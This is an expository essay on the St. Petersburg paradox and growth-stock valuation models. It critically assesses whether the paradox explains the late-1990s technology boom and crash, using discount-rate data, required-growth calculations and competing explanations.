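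Durand's last reason was prudence: an investor who follows Whitworth's rule puts only a fraction of his funds into any one company. This limits the total Paul spends on the shares, so he would not offer an infinite sum, but it does not limit the price per share, because he can buy fewer shares when the price is high.

Durand ended pessimistically. He wrote that discount formulas probably work well for safe short-term bonds but become less reliable as payments become more distant and less certain, with growth stocks as the extreme case. Some of the world's best minds had failed for two centuries to agree on a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox, which suggested to him that the growth-stock problem "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution". Graham (1957) quoted these words within two months in an article for financial analysts.

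The comparison is weaker here than in the mathematics because perpetual growth is only a forecast, and an investor who finds it absurd can make another. Peter's infinite payoff follows from the rules of his game, so anyone who changes those rules is answering a different question.

### Forecasts that give a finite price

Williams had already derived the formula for perpetual growth in 1938, but he considered it unrealistic and worked out another for dividends that grow quickly at first and then level off. With this second formula, the price is always finite. If dividends never exceed 20 ducats a year, the share cannot be worth more than 20/0.07, or about 286 ducats, however fast they grow. The difficulty is knowing the level at which dividends will stop growing.

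Malkiel (1963), in *Equity yields, growth, and the structure of share prices*, limited the period of fast growth instead. In his model, earnings and dividends grow at an unusual rate for N years, after which the share sells for the same multiple of its earnings as the average share. Its value today is the present value of the dividends over those N years and of the final price. Malkiel and Cragg (1970), in *Expectations and the Structure of Share Prices*, listed what was wrong with the perpetual formula. It cannot value a company that pays no dividends, it gives infinite prices, and it requires growth forecasts "from now till Kingdom come", while the analysts they studied looked only five years ahead.

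Suppose a company pays no dividends, its earnings grow by 20 percent a year, and its shares sell for the market average of 15 times earnings when that growth ends. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the company is worth about 27 times its present earnings if the growth lasts five years and 47 times if it lasts ten. Both figures double if the market average at the end is 30 times earnings. The price today therefore depends on how other investors will value shares in the future. Cragg and Malkiel (1982) acknowledged in *Valuation Models and Earnings Growth* that self-fulfilling forecasts could at times dominate a share's price.

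Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2016, *Annals of Finance*) let growth fade gradually. In their model, next year's growth rate is a weighted average of this year's rate and a long-run mean, plus a random shock. The weight φ on this year's rate measures how long unusual growth persists. If φ is 0.6, the long-run mean is 5 percent and a company is growing at 30 percent, its expected growth in the following three years is 20, 14 and 10.4 percent.

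They price risk with the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory in which investors demand a higher return from assets that tend to do badly when the whole market does. The share has a finite price if its long-run growth rate is below

R + mβ/(1 − φ) − σ²/(2(1 − φ)²).

R is the interest rate on safe loans, and m is the extra return investors expect from the market as a whole. β measures how closely shocks to the company's growth follow the market, and σ² is the variance of those shocks. The last term is included because fluctuations raise the average future dividend. For example, logarithmic growth rates of +10 and −10 percent average zero, but the resulting dividends average half a percent more than the starting dividend.

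From 1927 to 2010, R averaged 3.7 percent and m averaged 8.04 percent. With these values, σ² = 0.01 and φ = 0, the growth limits are 7.2 percent for β = 0.5, 11.2 percent for β = 1 and 15.3 percent for β = 1.5. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto compare these with a limit of 3.7 percent for constant growth and call their condition much less restrictive. They add that no company could grow permanently at such rates.

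Most of that difference comes from the treatment of risk. The old formula gives 3.7 percent if investors discount at the safe rate. For a share of average risk, adding the 8.04 percent raises the old limit to 11.7 percent, slightly higher than the new one. If a company's growth is unrelated to the market, so that β is zero, the new limit is 3.2 percent, stricter than the old one. The fading of growth removes the current growth rate from the condition, so a company can grow by 50 percent this year and still have a finite price.

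The model also includes its own coin game, in which the chance of heads can change from toss to toss. With β at 1 and φ at 0.5, that chance rises from about 11 percent on the first toss towards 19 percent. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto describe the result as an indirect solution to the paradox, but the model doesn't change Peter's original game, in which the coin is fair and the payoffs keep doubling.

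### Finite prices that are still unreliable

A share can meet every one of these conditions and remain very hard to price. Suppose that its dividends rise by 20 percent a year up to a certain year and then by 3 or 4 percent a year forever. At a discount rate of 7 percent, its price is this many times the first dividend:

| Last year of fast growth | Price if later growth is 3% | Price if later growth is 4% |
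|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 57 |
| 10 | 84 | 107 |
| 15 | 155 | 197 |
| 20 | 281 | 355 |

Two investors who differ only on whether the fast growth lasts ten years or fifteen will disagree about the price by a factor of almost two. Raising the discount rate to 8 percent lowers the price from 84 to 65. Even in the ten-year case, four-fifths of the price comes from dividends paid after the fast growth ends.

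Professional forecasts do not settle such disagreements. Malkiel and Cragg found that investment firms' growth forecasts for 178 large companies, together with dividends and measures of risk, explained year-end share prices from 1961 to 1965 extremely well. But they also cited research, some of it their own, in which analysts' forecasts had little relation to companies' later growth.

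## Whether the paradox explains the boom and crash of technology stocks

Székely and Richards argue that the late 1990s met both conditions for an infinite price in Durand's game, because interest rates were low and buyers of technology shares assumed that the companies would keep growing fast forever. In their view, this is why buyers paid such high prices for the shares.

Buyers can make this mistake without knowing the formula if they believe that growth will always exceed the return they require. The formula would also help explain why prices fell so far. At a discount rate of 7 percent, lowering the forecast of perpetual growth from 6.5 to 5 percent cuts the price by 75 percent, close to the 78 percent that the Nasdaq lost.

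Investors were clearly enthusiastic about technology stocks. Sornette reports in *Stock Market Speculation* that science and technology funds took in 30 percent of the net money flowing into mutual funds in January 2000, compared with 8.7 percent for funds that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In December 1996, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had driven prices too high, which might lead to "prolonged contractions".

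On this basis, the article makes three increasingly bold claims: that the paradox "explains some of" the rise in prices, that Durand's work foretold the fall, and that an analysis of the paradox could have prevented both the rise and the fall. Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the third, which also requires that buyers would have behaved differently if they had known about Durand's work.

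### Interest rates in the late 1990s

The article puts the Federal Reserve's discount rate near a historical low. The central bank's own figures are these:

| Date | Discount rate |
|---|---|
| Late 1954 | 1.5% |
| Mid-1981 | 14% |
| July 1992 to May 1994 | 3% |
| February 1996 to October 1998 | 5% |
| November 1998 to August 1999 | 4.5% |
| 10 March 2000 (Nasdaq peak) | 5.25% |
| December 2001 | 1.25% |
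| November 2002 | 0.75% |

The discount rate was low compared with the 1980s, but well above its level in the early 1990s and about three times its level in 1954. It also moved in the wrong direction for this explanation during the steepest part of the boom, rising by three-quarters of a point between November 1998 and March 2000. Over the same months, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from below 5 percent to above 6 percent, and the Nasdaq climbed from less than 2,000 to more than 5,000. The discount rate did reach a historical low in November 2002, but by then the index was more than 70 percent below its peak.

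A rate for short, secured loans to banks is the wrong one for valuing shares, because shareholders wait for decades without collateral and may lose everything. If a company's dividends grow by 6 percent a year forever, its value is infinite at a discount rate of 5 percent. At 16 percent, which Ofek and Richardson, in *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, consider a more reasonable cost of capital for internet companies, the company is worth ten times its first dividend.

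Falling interest rates probably contributed to the long rise in share prices that began in the 1980s. The New York Review of Books named them as a main cause, along with rising profits and falling inflation. But that applies to shares in general and does not explain why technology shares rose so much more than others.

### How buyers arrived at their prices

If the formula pushed prices up, buyers must have used it or reasoned in a similar way, but the article gives no data on whether they did. The formula was certainly familiar. *Stock Valuation and Investor Expectations* (2025) quotes the remark that all top-tier business schools teach it and that financial firms use it widely. However, it is hard to see how anyone could have used it to price a typical technology company.

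With a discount rate of 5 percent and growth of 25 percent, the formula D/(i − g) gives minus five times the dividend, while the sum of discounted dividends it is meant to calculate is infinite. Neither result helps an investor decide whether to pay 50 dollars or 500 for a share. Many of the companies also paid no dividend to put into the formula. Cisco, which made network equipment and was among the most valuable companies in the world in 2000, paid its first dividend in 2011.

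Growth forecasts from the time provide another test of the explanation. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor, used them in *Big-Cap Tech Stocks* (2000), published in the Wall Street Journal four days after the Nasdaq's peak. Analysts expected the earnings of the S&P 500 companies to grow by 12.5 percent a year for five years, and Siegel assumed that investors wanted a return of 10 percent. Anyone who extended this forecast forever would have found the whole index, including its ordinary companies, infinitely valuable, but it sold for 28.6 times earnings. Investors in ordinary companies evidently did not extend such forecasts forever, so Székely and Richards need evidence that investors in technology companies did.

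Analysts seem to have adapted their methods to the prices. Shares in Netscape, which made an early web browser, closed at $58.25 on their first day of public trading in August 1995. This price looked absurdly high by the usual measure, the price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by a year's earnings per share). According to Investment Dealers' Digest (2000), analysts who called internet shares too expensive would be advising clients against the most popular shares in the market, and their banks would lose the business of taking internet companies public. So they turned to "forward multiples", which compare the price with expected future earnings.

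If analysts chose their valuation methods to justify prices that already existed, those methods cannot have caused the initial rise in prices. Nor is using forward multiples a mistake in itself. Ohlson and Rueangsuwan (2026) compare the valuation models in popular textbooks and conclude that forecast earnings and forward price-earnings ratios should be central in practice.

Some buyers may not have tried to value companies at all. Andrew Tobias' *Are Internet Stocks Today's Tulips* quotes John Brennan, the head of the fund company Vanguard, as saying that many individual investors had turned from long-term investing to trading. Someone who plans to sell next month has to guess next month's price, but has little reason to care about dividends over the next century.

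### The growth that prices required

Ofek and Richardson calculated how much internet companies would have to grow to justify their stock prices. They studied 400 of these companies, which in February 2000 made up 6 percent of the value of the American stock market. The companies lost money as a group, so to calculate a price-earnings ratio, Ofek and Richardson assumed that they already had the profit margins of older firms in the same line of business. The fifty online retailers, for example, had sales of $4.459 billion and a combined loss of $3.565 billion. At the 1.9 percent margin of ordinary retailers, they would have earned about $85 million. Their market value of $72.7 billion was 856 times that amount. For all 400 companies, the ratio was 605.

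As in Malkiel's model, let earnings grow at a rate g for T years, after which the shares sell for an ordinary multiple M of earnings. If the companies reinvest everything they earn and investors are to receive a return of r a year, then

605 × ((1 + r)/(1 + g))^T = M.

This gives the following growth rates:

| Years of fast growth | Final price-earnings ratio | Investors' yearly return | Required growth in earnings |
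|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0% | 40.6% |
| 30 | 20 | 0% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 20 | 16% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 30 | 16% | 28.2% |

Growth of 63.1 percent a year for ten years multiplies earnings by about 133. Ofek and Richardson compare this with a study of companies between 1951 and 1998, in which a firm at the threshold of the top 2 percent grew by only 31.3 percent a year over ten years, multiplying its earnings by about 15. The internet companies as a group would have needed almost nine times that multiple, starting from a level of profit they had not yet reached.

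Ofek and Richardson found that the age of internet companies explained less than 1 percent of the differences in their price-earnings ratios. They were testing whether the companies looked expensive relative to their current sales just because they were unusually young.

Siegel did a similar calculation for large technology companies, most of them well established and profitable. Nine had price-earnings ratios above 100, a level that, he wrote, no large company's later record had ever justified. He assumed that earnings would grow at the rate analysts forecast for five years and then at the same rate for another five, and that investors wanted a return of 15 percent a year. On these assumptions Cisco, with forecast growth of 29.5 percent a year, would go from 148 times earnings to 41 times in ten years. It would need another five or six years of the same growth to reach the 21 times he projected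 for the S&P 500, and its earnings would then be about 55 times their starting level. *Stock Valuation and Investor Expectations* cites studies in which companies typically keep an advantage over their competitors for less than ten years, though a few with strong brands or patents may keep it for 18 to 30.

So prices did depend on expectations of extraordinary growth, as Székely and Richards say. Differences between companies fit this too, since analysts expected 55.9 percent growth from Yahoo, which traded at 623 times earnings, and 20.7 percent from Nortel, which traded at 106 times. But buyers didn't have to expect growth above the discount rate forever to pay these prices. In the formula, any finite price corresponds to a growth rate below the discount rate. For an investor who discounts at 16 percent, a ratio of 605 would correspond to perpetual growth of 15.83 percent, if the company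 could pay out all its earnings and still grow. Buyers could therefore overpay badly without expecting enough growth to make a stock's value infinite.

### Warnings that investors already had

Durand's analogy remained known, as Graham's writings show. Peter Bernstein also applied the paradox to growth shares in *Against the Gods* (1996), a best-selling history of risk that is on the article's reading list.

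In April 2000 the physicist Didier Sornette discussed what he called the "growth stock paradox" and concluded from the same formula, nearly opposite to Székely and Richards, that high prices for internet companies might be less irrational than people believed. With a safe interest rate of 5 percent, an allowance of 10 percent for risk, and expected growth of 14.5 percent, a share is worth 210 times its current dividend, compared with 21 times without growth or risk. An investor who knew the mathematics could therefore have used it to defend the prices.

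Sornette also suggested that when growth, after the allowance for risk, exceeds the safe rate, the formula no longer determines a price and investors may start to imitate one another, as atoms in iron can line up and form a magnet without outside influence. This account is perhaps the best defense of the modest claim, because the paradox then explains why valuation broke down, even if nobody paid a price derived from the formula.

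Just below that point, small changes in forecasts have a large effect on the price. If expected growth in Sornette's example falls from 14.5 to 13.5 percent, the price falls from 210 to 70 times the dividend. He thought this sensitivity might explain the market's large reactions to news. His examples include the telephone equipment maker Lucent, which sold for about 100 times earnings and lost 28 percent in a day in January 2000 after a profit warning. But stocks without extreme growth forecasts could also fall sharply after bad news. Procter & Gamble sold for only 22 times earnings and lost 30 percent in a day that March.

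It is also doubtful that Durand predicted the crash, since he gave no date and no price above which a share was too expensive. His argument applied equally to growth shares in 1957 and in 2000, so investors could not have used it to decide when to sell.

Another difficulty with the claim about prevention is that knowing prices were too high did not make it profitable to act on that knowledge. The Nasdaq stood at about 1,300 when Greenspan gave his speech. It then almost quadrupled, and did not fall back below 1,300 until 2002. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2004 that hedge funds, among the most sophisticated investors, had held large amounts of technology shares during the boom and sold many of them before prices collapsed. If these funds knew that prices were too high, a lesson on the St. Petersburg paradox would not have stopped them from buying. An individual who took Durand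 seriously could have avoided the losses by staying out of the market, but preventing the boom would have required many others to do the same.

### Uncertainty as a reason for high prices

Pastor and Veronesi argue, in a paper on the Nasdaq published in its final form in 2006, that the prices may have been reasonable. Suppose investors discount at 7 percent a year and do not know whether a company's dividends will grow by 3 percent or by 6 percent a year forever. If the first dividend is 1 ducat, the share is worth 25 ducats in the first case and 100 in the second. If both cases are equally likely, its expected value is 62.5 ducats. If investors were certain that dividends would grow at the average rate, 4.5 percent, the share would be worth only 40 ducats. Uncertainty adds 22.5 ducats because fast growth raises the value by more than slow growth lowers it.

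In the same example, the price can also crash without investors having made a mistake. If they learn that growth will be only 3 percent, the price drops from 62.5 to 25 ducats, a loss of 60 percent. Pastor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty about future profits would justify the Nasdaq's peak and judged the amount high but plausible. Such uncertainty would also help explain why technology shares were so volatile.

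This account resembles Durand's because in both, a small number of very good outcomes provide most of the value. If there is any chance that dividends will grow at the discount rate forever, the expected value is infinite again. Pastor and Veronesi avoid this by assuming that competition eventually ends unusual profits.

However, uncertainty does not lower the average earnings needed to justify the prices. Suppose that the internet companies had a one-in-four chance of succeeding as a group and would otherwise become worthless. On Ofek and Richardson's assumptions of ten years and a 16 percent return, their earnings would have to grow about 530-fold if they succeeded, four times the increase needed if success were certain. To justify the prices, one has to believe that such growth had a real chance of happening, and the uncertainty account does not prove that it did.

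Some prices were also too high for any amount of uncertainty about growth to justify. In March 2000 the network company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm, which made pocket computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders. Each 3Com share would bring its owner about one and a half Palm shares. At the end of the first day of trading, Palm shares cost $95 and 3Com shares $82. Anyone who wanted Palm shares could have bought a 3Com share for $82 and got about $143 worth of Palm, plus a stake in the rest of 3Com. The economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler later made this case famous. It shows that some buyers paid far too much even when the correct comparison was simple, though it does not show that the whole Nasdaq was overpriced.

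### Optimists and short sellers

Investors who think a share is too expensive can normally sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back later for less. If short selling is too difficult or risky, pessimists can only stay away, and the price reflects the views of the optimists. Ofek and Richardson argue that this happened with internet shares. Individual investors, many of them new to the market, owned an unusually large part of these shares. As evidence that short selling was difficult, Ofek and Richardson cite the cost of borrowing internet shares and gaps between share prices and the prices implied by options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price.

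They attribute the crash to the end of restrictions on insiders selling their shares. The people who had founded or financed a company usually had to promise not to sell for some months after its first public sale of shares. In the spring of 2000, such restrictions ended on shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The insiders could then sell, and less optimistic opinions began to affect the price. This account explains why prices fell when they did, which neither Durand's formula nor a general belief in growth can do.

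Ofek and Richardson call their case against market rationality circumstantial. Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz challenged the part about short selling in 2006. Using option prices recorded during the trading day, they found almost no gap between actual share prices and the prices implied by options. They also found that ordinary investors could have used options to bet against internet shares cheaply. If so, it is unclear why more pessimists did not do this. One possible reason is the risk of losing money while prices kept rising.

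Knowledge at Wharton reports the economist Robert Shiller's view that rising prices attracted new buyers, who pushed prices up further and so attracted still more. Investors then justified these prices with a theory that technology would raise productivity and therefore profits. On this account, the belief in endless growth was partly a result of the boom, while Székely and Richards treat it as a cause. Such a process could start or stop at almost any time, so Shiller's account does little to explain why the turning point came in March 2000.

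### Later responses to the article

The article drew a published criticism within a year. EconPapers' online contents list for *The American Statistician* includes a two-page discussion from 2005 by Susan Belden, "Moving Beyond the St. Petersburg Paradox to Understand Growth Stock Valuation". Székely and Richards (2005) replied in *Response*, printed directly after it in the August issue.

Libor repeated the original conclusion in 2011 without testing it. She wrote that i/g was approximately zero for many high-tech companies. Even with the Federal Reserve's rate of about 5 percent as i, a ratio of 0.01 would require growth of 500 percent a year. The fastest growth forecast in Siegel's table was 55.9 percent, for Yahoo. That gives a ratio of 0.09 with i at 5 percent, and 0.27 with i at the 15 percent return that Siegel thought investors would want.
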